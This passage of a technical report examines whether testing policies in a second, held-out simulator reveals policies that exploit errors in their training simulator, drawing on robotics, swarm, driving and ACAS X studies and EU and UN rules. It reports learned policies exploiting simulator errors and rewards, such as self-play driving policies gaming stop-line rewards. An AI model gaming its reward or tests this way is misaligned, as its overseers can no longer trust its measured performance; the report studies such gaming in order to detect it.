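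Policies trained jointly in several simulators still need to be tested in a simulator they were not trained in. The policy trained in all three simulators failed 7% of the time in Isaac Gym and 0% in Isaac Sim, which greatly understated its 44% failure rate in MuJoCo.

### Engines with the same errors

Testing a policy in a second simulator is a weak check if the two simulators have correlated errors, and their product names don't always show whether they do. MuJoCo Warp is the main contact solver in Newton, which Isaac Lab can use instead of PhysX. According to NVIDIA's tutorial, MuJoCo's own training tools also use MuJoCo Warp. A policy trained in Isaac Lab and tested in MuJoCo may therefore have been trained and tested with the same solver.

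In an extreme case, *∇Mimic* reports policies trained in an engine called NablaEngine whose final scores differed by at most 0.001 when tested in MuJoCo Warp. According to *∇PO* (2026), NablaEngine builds its simulation from a MuJoCo model and uses MuJoCo's method of solving contacts. The match is good evidence that the developers reproduced MuJoCo correctly, but this test can't detect a policy that exploits the way MuJoCo solves contacts.

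*RFW-W* (2026) measured how similarly four physics engines behave by dropping 2,257 simulated objects from three heights in five orientations. An object passed if enough of its drops met limits on movement, rotation and overlap. The result was the same in all four engines for 81% of the objects. MuJoCo and Genesis matched most often, on 94% of objects. PyBullet and MuJoCo matched on 88%, but given their pass rates, about 78% would match by chance.

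A policy may fail to transfer between two simulators even if dropped objects behave similarly in both. MuJoCo and Genesis were the most similar pair in the dropped-object test, yet only 12% of episodes succeeded when Lei and colleagues moved their Genesis policy to MuJoCo. Unlike a falling object, a policy can learn to reach the situations where two engines differ.

All four engines also used the same estimated masses and collision shapes. An error in these estimates would have been present in all four, so their results could match and still be wrong. To test for such errors, a team needs new measurements of the objects as well as a new engine.

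### A simulator from another team

Driving researchers can often use a simulator that somebody else built from different recordings. Policies trained by self-play have sometimes done very well in such simulators. The GIGAFLOW policy beat the best earlier planners on nuPlan, and *TerraZero* (2026) reports that its self-play policy also outscored the planners that had led the benchmark.

Outside benchmarks can also reveal faults in a policy's behaviour. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* analysed why policies trained on a map of Tartu did worse on CARLA and Waymax. The policies relied on other cars to cooperate, ignored stop signs, and had learned to exploit the reward at traffic-light stop lines. The last two faults concern the training rules and rewards, which would have stayed the same in a test that changed the physics engine but kept the scoring.

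Separate teams may still make the same simplifications. The tests of GIGAFLOW on nuPlan and Waymax use different recordings, but both use the Intelligent Driver Model to control the other cars' speed. A policy that exploits that model's instant braking could pass both benchmarks.

A failure in an outside simulator can also be caused by the simulator rather than the policy. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. When they searched for difficult roads in a single simulator, only 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the others.

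MultiSim runs each road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which the car fails in both. This raised the share of confirmed failures to 70%, compared with 65% for the method in *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which searches in two simulators separately and merges the results. MultiSim suits engineers who want a short list of likely defects, but it is less suited to finding simulator exploitation. An exploit typically succeeds in the training simulator and fails elsewhere, and the search gives low priority to roads on which the simulators disagree.

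### How a simulator stops being held out

A held-out simulator can stop being an independent test even if nobody trains a policy in it. A team might keep whichever of ten versions scores best in that simulator, or adjust the reward until the policy passes there. This selection makes the held-out failure rate too low, just as it does in the training simulator.

A simple pass mark doesn't stop an unsafe policy from passing by chance when a team tests many policies. Suppose 5% of unsafe policies pass because the held-out simulator's errors make them look safe. If a team tests ten unsafe policies and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It helps to record how many policies the team has tested and to keep another simulator for a single test at the end.

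That requires at least three simulators, but many teams maintain only one good one. *Too Much of a Good Thing*, by researchers at the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, explains why it is hard for teams to move beyond a single simulator. Engineers spend a long time measuring joint friction, delays and motor properties, then tuning a simulator until it matches the robot. Simulators use different solvers, so values tuned for one may not work in another, and engineers have to repeat much of the work for each new simulator.

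The paper argues that lock-in also makes learning harder, especially for large robots. If a robot is made c times larger in every dimension, the joint stiffness it needs grows as c⁴ but the available motor torque grows only as c³, so the random movements that reinforcement learning uses for exploration hit the torque limits more often. A less realistic simulator can leave those limits out until the policy has learned to walk.

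Apptronik's team trained walking policies for its humanoid, Apollo, in two simulators. The first policy learned in Isaac Lab, in a simplified model without joint friction, delays or torque limits, while a second network learned to predict the robot's next joint positions and foot contacts. The team then trained a new policy in its carefully tuned MuJoCo simulator, rewarding it for following those predictions, and put that policy on the robot.

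This makes it easier to try new simulators for the early part of training, but it doesn't provide a held-out test. The final policy was trained in MuJoCo, so its measured failure rate there tends to be too low, as is usual when a policy is tested in its training simulator. The Isaac Lab model can't replace MuJoCo as the test because it leaves out the delays and motor limits of a real robot. To get an independent result before using hardware, the team would have to tune a third simulator and keep it out of training.

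## How well a second simulator predicts reality

A second simulator is worth tuning and keeping out of training only if it predicts real performance better than the training simulator does. In the most thorough test of this, two researchers in swarm robotics compared simulated and real scores for more than a thousand control programs.

### A second model in the role of reality

Ligot and Birattari (2018) used only simulations to challenge the usual explanation of the reality gap, which is that reality is more complicated than any simulator. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, they used algorithms to design control programs for robot swarms in one simulation model, then ran the programs in another, which they called a *pseudo-reality*. Performance dropped, and rank inversions appeared between the two models.

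The pseudo-reality was no more complex than the design model. Both ran in the ARGoS simulator and differed only in the amount of random noise. The pseudo-reality had three times as much noise on wheel speeds and 18 times as much on light readings, and its robots failed to locate a neighbour 90% of the time instead of 85%. Noise on the obstacle and floor sensors was the same in both.

Ligot and Birattari had picked these values by trial and error to reproduce an earlier result. Neural networks evolved with EvoStick had beaten programs built from ready-made modules in simulation, then lost to them on real e-puck robots. The hand-picked model shows that a rank inversion doesn't require a more complex world, but it can't show how common such inversions are.

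Ligot and Birattari, in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, therefore repeated the test with many pseudo-realities, drawing their noise settings at random from a range around the design model's. Performance dropped again, but part of the drop may reflect a harder task, because most of the pseudo-realities were noisier than the design model. For example, the light noise setting was 0.05 in the design model and anywhere from 0 to 1.5 in the pseudo-realities, so about 97% of draws were higher.

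### Predicting the real scores of 1,021 controllers

In a 2022 study, Ligot and Birattari checked such predictions against real robots. They reused 1,021 control programs that 18 design methods had produced in seven earlier projects. The programs covered 45 missions, such as gathering on a black spot or carrying virtual items to a nest. Evolved neural networks made up 49% of the programs, combinations of modules made up 38%, and people had designed the rest.

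The researchers predicted each program's real score in three ways. The median squared relative error was 1.0 for predictions from the design model, 0.26 for the hand-picked pseudo-reality, and 0.41 for a pseudo-reality with randomly drawn noise settings. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 100%, 51% and 64% of the real score.

| Programs | Design model | Hand-picked pseudo-reality | Random pseudo-reality |
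|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 51% | 64% |
| Evolved neural networks | 510% | 100% | 126% |
| Built from modules | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Designed by people | 28% | 24% | 30% |

Suppose a swarm controlled by evolved networks collects 10 items in reality. If the typical errors are overestimates, the design model would predict about 61 items and the hand-picked pseudo-reality about 20. The second prediction is much closer but still about twice the real score.

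The pseudo-realities made almost no difference for the other programs, whose real scores the design model had already predicted fairly well. This is reassuring, because a second simulator could reduce overestimates just by sharply lowering every score. If the pseudo-realities had done that, their predictions for modular and human-designed programs should have been much worse than the design model's.

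Ligot and Birattari also tested whether the hand-picked pseudo-reality predicted better because it was more realistic. They designed 80 new programs, half in each model, and ran each one on 20 real e-pucks. Evolved networks lost 81% of their simulated score on the robots if they were designed in the original model and 86% if they were designed in the pseudo-reality. Modular programs lost 29% and 25%, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so there is no sign that designing programs in the pseudo-reality worked better. It probably predicted better because no algorithm had optimized the 1,021 programs in it.

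### Choosing the better of two controllers

The pseudo-realities were much less useful for ranking programs. Ligot and Birattari compared 43,520 pairs of programs, each pair drawn from a single earlier project. Guessing would identify the better program about half the time. The design model did so 47% of the time, the random pseudo-reality 51%, and the hand-picked one 54%.

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing policies of different kinds, such as an evolved network and a modular program. In these comparisons, the hand-picked pseudo-reality was right 67% of the time and the design model 51%. When both policies were of the same kind, the figures were 46% and 45%.

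Noise in the real scores limits how well any predictor can do. The data contain 1,385 real runs for 1,021 programs, so most programs ran only once on the robots. When two programs are about equally good, a single run of each often ranks the worse one higher. Choosing the worse program from such a pair also loses little real performance. On average, following the design model's choice lost 26% of the better program's real score, compared with 22% for the hand-picked pseudo-reality.

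Ligot and Birattari had also tuned that pseudo-reality to earlier results for two missions that appear again among the 45, which gave it an advantage. Random models predict almost as well with less precise tuning. Taking the median score from 50 of them reduced the typical error from 64% to 54%, compared with 51% for the hand-picked model. But the researchers had also tuned the range of random settings by hand.

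Using 500 random models was no better than using 50, and the rankings from 500 were slightly worse. All the models vary the same five noise settings and share the simulator's other errors. The distance between a random model's settings and the design model's had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the random model's predictions, so that distance is little use for choosing a second simulator.

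All these results are mission scores, such as the number of items collected, not failure rates. A score can be off by half because the robots work slowly, even if they never fail outright. The study supports using a held-out model to detect large overestimates, but it gives no factor for converting a simulated failure rate into a real one.

### The same driving tests in two simulators

Driving studies do count failures. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was deliberately simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. Moving the test to Pro-SiVIC still took considerable work during a two-month research visit.

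An evolutionary algorithm searched for dangerous scenarios by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all collisions or near misses. A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. By this measure the simulators gave similar results, with violations in 57% of scenarios in PreScan and 59% in Pro-SiVIC.

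The researchers then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Scenarios from | Original result | Number | Violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Violation | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| PreScan | Pedestrian detected | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Violation | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Pedestrian detected | 164 | 0 |

The two simulators produced the same result on 94% of the scenarios from Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those from PreScan. A single agreement rate for a pair of simulators is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tests. Two simulators can also produce nearly equal failure rates but differ on which situations are dangerous.

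Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close but PeVi detected the pedestrian. So the simulators differed more in how the car and pedestrian moved than in what PeVi could detect.

The search for dangerous scenarios may explain some of these disappearances. It kept the scenarios that looked worst in one simulator, including some that looked bad only because of that simulator's errors. Training does the opposite, favoring errors that make a policy look good. A high failure rate among the scenarios the search found can't offset the optimism in a trained policy's ordinary failure rate, because the two rates cover different sets of situations.

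Borg and colleagues did not test with a real car, so the 151 cases could be false alarms in PreScan or missed dangers in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi performed badly at high speed in both simulators. It missed the pedestrian in every scenario in which the car was going at least 72 km/h.

### Adding a third simulator

A failure that occurs in two simulators may not occur in a third, as Sorokin and colleagues found with some of the lane-keeping systems they tested. They searched for failures in two simulators at once, then ran a sample of those failures five times each in a third. They counted a failure as confirmed only if the car left its lane all five times.

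Udacity, the simulator left out of the search, confirmed 98% and 99% of the failures found jointly in BeamNG and Donkey for two of the three systems, but only about 26% for the third, TCP. Searching in BeamNG and Udacity worked better for TCP, with 80% of failures confirmed in Donkey. The best pair of simulators therefore depended on the system, and a team wouldn't know in advance which pair that was.

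The near-perfect rates may also be due more to Udacity than to the driving systems. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that Udacity's car couldn't steer as sharply as the others. A car that steers poorly will leave its lane on many difficult roads, so its simulator will confirm most failures found in other simulators, including false alarms.

Simulators are more likely to agree on easy roads. Before the search, the researchers ran all three systems on 16 types of simpler road, ten times each, and no car failed in any simulator. The disagreements that a classifier predicted during the search were mostly on roads that fell between the kinds where the car passed and the kinds where it failed. On those roads, a small difference in steering or rendering can change the result. Simulators could therefore agree almost perfectly about a policy on routine tests even if it behaves unpredictably near its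 limits.

### Checking against a model of a particular car

*Two is Better Than One* compares two general-purpose simulators with a *digital twin*, a simulator built to match one particular vehicle. The vehicle is a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving model car. These tests did not use the real car, so they compare simulators only with each other.

The researchers grouped test roads by number of turns and sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the car's failure rate in BeamNG by its failure rate in Udacity and compared the product with its failure rate in the twin. They did this for three driving networks, each trained once on ordinary simulator images and once on images altered to look real.

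Across the six cases, the correlation between the product and the twin's failure rate ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. The product correlated more strongly than either simulator alone in four cases, sometimes narrowly, and less strongly than either in one. When the researchers instead predicted failures from how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the pair in all six cases.

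Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates removes some false alarms. On one group of roads with three turns, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG or the twin, so the product was correctly zero. But the product doesn't estimate the failure rate. If a car fails on half the roads in both simulators and in reality, the product is only 25%. The method also misses any failure that only one simulator reproduces, even if that simulator is right.

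The driving networks had trained on images from all three simulators, including the twin. Because no simulator was held out, the experiment can't show whether testing in a second simulator reveals policies that exploit the first.

### The twin and the real car

A twin is useful as a reference only if it behaves like the real vehicle. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested this with a physical Donkey Car on an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. They trained three kinds of network on laps driven by a person, with separate versions for the simulator and the real car. All six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

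Steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the twin and on the real car, but the cars' positions on the track differed significantly. The real car followed a more jagged path with more frequent corrections. Comparing only the steering would have overstated the twin's accuracy.

The researchers then disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. With three networks, this made 285 test conditions, each tried for one lap in the simulator and one on the real track. The failure rates were close, at 69% in simulation and 72% in reality, but the severity of the result matched in only 58% of conditions. The result was worse on the real track in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%.

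The cases that matter most for safety are those in which the simulated car passed and the real one failed. The simulated car passed in 86 conditions, and the real car failed in 25 of them (29%). In 21 of those 25, the real car left the track and couldn't return.

The simulator underestimated failures from blur and darkness, but it overestimated failures from attacks, in which the researchers added patterns to the images calculated to push the steering to one side. These attacks caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated tests but only 22 of 36 real ones, and no attack had a worse result on the real track than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary more, which makes a precisely calculated pattern less effective.

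They also found a way to choose which simulated passes to check on the real track. They ran each network many times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much its steering varied. Retesting only the 42 of 86 conditions with above-median variation would have caught 21 of the 25 real-track failures.

The simulated and real cars used separately trained networks, so the 29% doesn't measure the effect of moving one fixed policy to hardware. The networks also learned by imitating a person rather than by maximizing a score in the simulator, so they had little opportunity to exploit its errors. Even so, more than a quarter of their simulated passes were wrong.

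### Policies trained on real robots

Simulators may be more reliable for testing policies that learned from real data. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated test environments for two widely used robot arms. The policies tested, such as RT-1-X and Octo, had trained on recordings of real robots. Across about 1,500 test episodes, their simulated performance correlated strongly with their real performance.

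They tried to match the arm's movements and the images, not every detail of the real scenes. For the movements, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed nearly the same path as the real one. For the images, they put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and covered the objects with textures taken from photographs.

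Li and colleagues wanted a simulator that ranks policies correctly, and they state that it isn't meant to replace real tests. They measure this with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For every pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The measure takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all policies:

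MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time in reality. If the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the bottom two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.30. An ordinary rank correlation is the same for both mistakes, although the first could easily be due to chance in the real tests. The Pearson correlation, which Kadian and colleagues used for Habitat, can be low even when the order is right, if the scores don't follow a straight line.

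A simulator can have a perfect MMRV or a perfect correlation and still get failure rates badly wrong. In SimFoundry's dish-stacking test, the simulator never misordered two policies whose real success rates differed, so its MMRV was zero, and the Pearson correlation was high, at 0.88. Yet two policies that never failed in the real trials had simulated failure rates of 36% and 66%.

Pham's simulated objects were also too hard for policies trained on real data. In DEXTERA, policies trained only on simulated data showed the opposite error, succeeding about twice as often in simulation as on hardware. This pattern is expected if training adapts a policy to its simulator. Different tasks and robots may explain some of the contrast, so it doesn't cleanly measure exploitation.

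SIMPLER's correlation applies to policies that never trained in SIMPLER. Li and colleagues hope researchers will use the scores to guide design decisions, but a lab that uses them to choose between versions of a policy can no longer treat SIMPLER as a held-out simulator, even if every version learned only from real data.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

A policy may pass in two simulators because it works in reality or because it exploits an error that both share. A pass in the second simulator is more reassuring the more often that simulator fails policies that exploit errors in the first.

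Suppose half of a team's policies are sound and half exploit errors in the training simulator. The second simulator fails 90% of the exploiting policies and, because of its own errors, 10% of the sound ones. A policy that passes then has a 90% chance of being sound, and one that fails has a 90% chance of being an exploiting policy.

Suppose the second simulator shares half of the errors that the policies exploit, so it catches only 45% of exploiters. A policy that fails is still 82% likely to be an exploiter, but one that passes is now only 62% likely to be sound, not much better than the 50% the team started with. Shared errors weaken the evidence from a pass far more than the evidence from a failure. A failure is therefore worth investigating even in a second simulator that closely resembles the first, as long as sound policies rarely fail there.

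The driving studies can't be used to estimate the catch rate, because their systems weren't optimized in one simulator and then tested in another that they hadn't trained in. The swarm study used that design but measured scores instead of failures. The excavator experiment described earlier comes closer, since its digging policy did well both in a second simulator and on the real machine. Estimating a catch rate would require testing many policies this way, including some that do well in their training simulator but fail on hardware.

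## What safety standards and developers require of simulated evidence

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence that a driverless car is safe, and the EU has detailed rules on how a manufacturer must show that its simulator is accurate. Those rules don't cover policies trained in the same simulator that tests them. Aviation engineers had kept training and testing separate a decade earlier, when they developed the collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

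### A table that tells pilots when to climb

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Engineers wrote its many rules by hand. The rules extend both flight paths in a straight line and assume that the pilot reacts after five seconds, but pilots' responses vary. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller's conflicting instruction.

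ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer optimizes. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain how they and their colleagues produced the table. They started with a design model, a *Markov decision process* with up to 10 million states that describe the positions and speeds of the aircraft. For each state, the model lists the possible advisories, the probability of each next state, and the penalties. The penalty is large for a near midair collision and small for an advisory, with an extra penalty for reversing an advisory.

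*Dynamic programming* then finds the cheapest action in every state by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The expected cost of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ onward. The table stores the action with the lowest Q, and that Q becomes V(s) for the next step back.

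Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 100 for an advisory. One step before the possible collision, the risk is 3% without an advisory and 0.5% if the pilot climbs. The expected penalty is 300 for issuing no advisory and 100 + 50 = 150 for "climb", so the table entry is "climb". If the risk without an advisory were only 1%, the expected penalty for issuing none would be 100, making that the better choice.

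The whole computation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. On board, the system estimates the state once a second and looks up the action.

Dynamic programming finds the best policy for the design model, even where the model is wrong. Kochenderfer and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. The resulting table never gives an advisory with less than five seconds to go, because in that model a late advisory is penalized and can't help. A real pilot who reacts in three seconds might have used such an advisory to avoid a collision. The actual ACAS X design model gives some probability to a wide range of delays.

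### Testing ACAS X on other encounters

The developers tested the table on encounters from four other sources:

- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert
- an *encounter model*, which generates new encounters that are statistically typical of US airspace
- models of particular procedures, such as landing on parallel runways, sometimes with added mistakes by pilots or controllers
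- stress tests based on flight paths from before TCAS, altered to make them harder to resolve

Near midair collisions are too rare for the recordings alone to give a reliable estimate of the risk, so the developers needed an encounter model. For each encounter the model generates, a simulation moves the aircraft forward, adds sensor errors, determines whether the system would give a command, and records the outcome. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) report that their laboratory's model was based on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites, while two older models used only 1,683 and 2,387.

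The design model has to be small enough for a computer to work through every state. An encounter model only has to produce one encounter at a time, so it can include more detailed flight paths.

The main safety measure is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near collisions without any system, there would be about 90 with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. (The paper gives the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The 54% is probably a slip, since it matches the share of TCAS's risk that remains.)

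ACAS X also reduced the overall alert rate by 40%, but not in every kind of encounter.

| Type of encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

Kochenderfer and colleagues blame the increase on the design model, which didn't explicitly include parallel approaches. They had left these out because such approaches are risky only when somebody makes a mistake. Measuring alerts in the design model alone would not have revealed the problem, but testing in separate models did so before anyone flew the system.

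However, the test encounters did not stay independent. Over six rounds of tests, a team of experts compared the results with TCAS and chose what to change, and engineers then revised the logic and ran all four sets again. The published results come from the end of this process, so they may be somewhat optimistic, though six rounds of changes chosen by experts give little opportunity to exploit the test encounters.

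The next planned check was a flight test in 2013. The developers intended to keep the existing TCAS sensors on the aircraft, so that any difference in performance would come from the new logic. Simulation has continued, and *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, mentions billions of virtual flight hours. Even that many hours can't correct an encounter model that leaves out something pilots do.

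### Proofs about ACAS X

A mathematical proof can cover every encounter of a certain kind instead of a sample. Researchers have analysed ACAS X this way by treating the aircraft as flat cylinders and looking at the encounter from the side. They then work out the safe region, which is the set of relative positions from which a given manoeuvre is sure to keep the cylinders apart. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that an earlier proof took hundreds of hours of human work with proof software. Its own method automatically derives an explicit description of the safe region from the flight path.

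Selection can't make such a proof optimistic. If an advisory is safe in every state that meets the proof's assumptions, optimization can't find one of those states where the advisory is unsafe.

But those assumptions are also a model, and they can be wrong. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), previous work assumed that the other aircraft keeps a constant horizontal and vertical speed. If the other pilot starts to descend, perhaps because of an advisory from their own system, the proof no longer applies. A proof usefully supplements simulated tests because it fails for different reasons, but its assumptions still need checking against how pilots really fly.

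### The EU's credibility assessment

Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how the EU approves the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It includes a *credibility assessment* for manufacturers that use simulated tests as evidence. The assessment covers how the manufacturer manages its simulation software, the competence of its staff, the software's scope and limits, the origin of its data, and how well the results match reality.

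To show that the simulation matches reality, a manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as vehicle positions, detection rates or the moment when braking starts. It then selects scenarios that cover as much of the system's operating conditions as possible and compares simulated results with real ones. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for agreement, so the manufacturer defines one and must justify it. It may validate the whole simulation or only parts of it, such as the camera model or the vehicle's steering.

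Some of the provisions could help find errors that a policy might exploit. Manufacturers must estimate numerical errors, including those from calculating motion in time steps. Some of Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures gained speed by exploiting errors of this kind. Manufacturers must also search widely for combinations of input values that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic.

A search over input values is still much narrower than training. A manufacturer that varies the road friction and the starting speeds of two cars may never find a simulator error that appears only after a particular series of steering and braking commands. A learning algorithm, however, tries millions of such series and keeps the ones that increase its reward.

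The heading "independent validation results" in the credibility assessment concerns who checks the simulator, and nothing under it requires a second simulator. The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete tool.

Under the provision closest to a sim-to-sim test, a manufacturer must quantify the uncertainty caused by its modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different modelling approaches "whenever possible". It could do this by running the driving system in another physics engine, but the provision would also allow an engine in which the system had trained.

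The assessment doesn't mention driving policies trained in the simulator, and it doesn't require a manufacturer to use separate simulators for development and testing. A manufacturer must document its calibration and validation data, but may calibrate and validate its simulator on the same recordings. That would make the simulator look more accurate than it is, even before any policy had trained in it.

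These rules are still current. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking and changed other parts of the existing regulation, but left the credibility assessment unchanged. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, advises manufacturers to include with their application a simulation handbook that documents the assessment. The handbook would be a natural place to record which simulators were used to train the policy.

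The EU requires manufacturers to report each year how their vehicles performed on the road and to show that this is consistent with the safety performance assessed before the vehicles went on sale. This check could reveal after approval that a predicted failure rate was too low. Suppose simulation predicted one collision per 10 million kilometres and the real rate is one per million. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year would have about five collisions in the first year instead of the predicted 0.5. The report would probably reveal the error, but only after people had been in those collisions. For rarer events, such as deaths, a small fleet could take many years to show a difference.

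### The UN regulation

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

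The rules contain few fixed tests and rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* and its monitoring of vehicles in use. One of the drafting group's chairs explained this approach at a meeting, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that follows vehicle regulation, quotes the meeting report. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also uses safety cases.

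Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions of the regulation that require manufacturers to explain how they choose test scenarios and set targets for *coverage*, which is how fully the tests represent the situations a vehicle may meet. Assessors then check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together provide enough coverage. Foretellix sells software for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in stressing these provisions.

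Testing a policy in more scenarios does not make the test independent of the simulator that trained it. If the other cars in that simulator always brake instantly, the policy could learn to cut in dangerously and still pass in rain, in fog, at night and in heavy traffic. Adding scenarios with the same braking behavior would not reveal the problem.

Track and road tests offer some independence because they don't contain the simulator's errors. But the most dangerous situations are the hardest to stage with real people, so manufacturers will tend to rely on simulation for them. If assessors add up coverage across all three kinds of test, they may not notice that all the evidence about a particular danger comes from the training simulator.

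Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of the draft regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, would let them do this virtually, within the capability of "the toolchain being used". If that toolchain is the manufacturer's own simulator, the test could catch a misreported result or a badly chosen scenario, but not a policy that exploits the simulator.

Regulators are still working on the details. GlobalAutoRegs lists a paper from October 2026 in which Japan proposes examining *end-to-end* systems, where a single AI model handles the whole driving task. According to the summary, such systems are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The summary doesn't include training and testing in the same simulator among these problems. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA is collecting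 comments until July 2027 for new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on advanced testing methods.

The UN's decisions may also affect vehicles that people drive themselves. *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing for other vehicle rules wanted to start from the text on automated driving. Any gap in that text could then spread to the other rules.

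### What developers publish

Some developers already test their policies in simulators that didn't train them. Comma.ai used MetaDrive, and Apple tested its GIGAFLOW policy on three outside benchmarks. In robotics, NVIDIA recommends testing a policy in a second simulator (a "sim-to-sim" test) before running it on hardware.

These examples come from research papers and tutorials, so they reveal little about how companies decide a product is ready for release. But they show that testing in a separate simulator is practical, at least for teams that can use one somebody else has built.

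### The case for one shared simulator

Good simulators take a lot of work. EU rules, for example, require a manufacturer to store every version used for certification, trace each result to the version that produced it, and document how it validated the models. A second simulator would need much of the same work, so a team with limited real data and staff might do better to use them all to make one simulator as accurate as possible.

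The earlier example of 1,000 equally good policies partly supports this argument. With a very accurate simulator, whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, the selected policy's estimated failure rate was about 2.1 times too low. If the team instead tested that policy in a cruder, independent simulator whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, half of the estimates would be wrong by a factor of more than 2.2. The cruder held-out simulator is therefore typically no more accurate than the shared one.

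But the shared simulator nearly always makes the policy look safer than it is, while the independent one is as likely to make it look more dangerous as safer. When deciding whether to put a car on the road, underestimating the danger is more harmful than overestimating it by the same amount.

The argument has a more serious problem, because a team can measure a simulator's accuracy only in situations it has compared with reality, and training may move the policy away from them. The 0.1 might be accurate for ordinary driving but far too small for what the policy has learned to do. Singh's adjusted simulators give reason for caution, since most produced policies that failed even though all predicted the robot's short-term motion better than the original did.

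A shared simulator also makes it easier to compare versions of a policy, because a change in the simulator can't explain a difference in their crash rates on the same scenarios. But if both versions trained in that simulator, the newer one may crash less often only because it learned to exploit more of the simulator's errors. This may have happened to the robot swarms that Birattari and colleagues trained for too long. Comparisons in a fixed simulator are fairest between policies that did not train in it.

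### The case for separation

Testing requires much less simulation than training. Singh needed only 80 test episodes to expose policies that had trained for millions of imagined steps. A held-out simulator can therefore use shorter time steps or more detailed sensor models that would make training impractically slow. The ACAS X developers divided the work this way, computing the table with a simplified model and testing it on separate, more detailed encounters.

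To expose a policy that exploits the training simulator's errors, a held-out simulator must have different errors and a low failure rate for policies known to be sound. It doesn't have to be better than the training simulator in every respect.

Testing in a separate simulator has its own drawbacks. A poor second simulator produces false alarms, and engineers who spend weeks investigating them may start to dismiss real failures too. A legal requirement for two simulators could also encourage manufacturers to buy the cheapest one that satisfies the rule, or to keep adjusting the policy until it passes in both, in which case the second simulator would no longer be held out.

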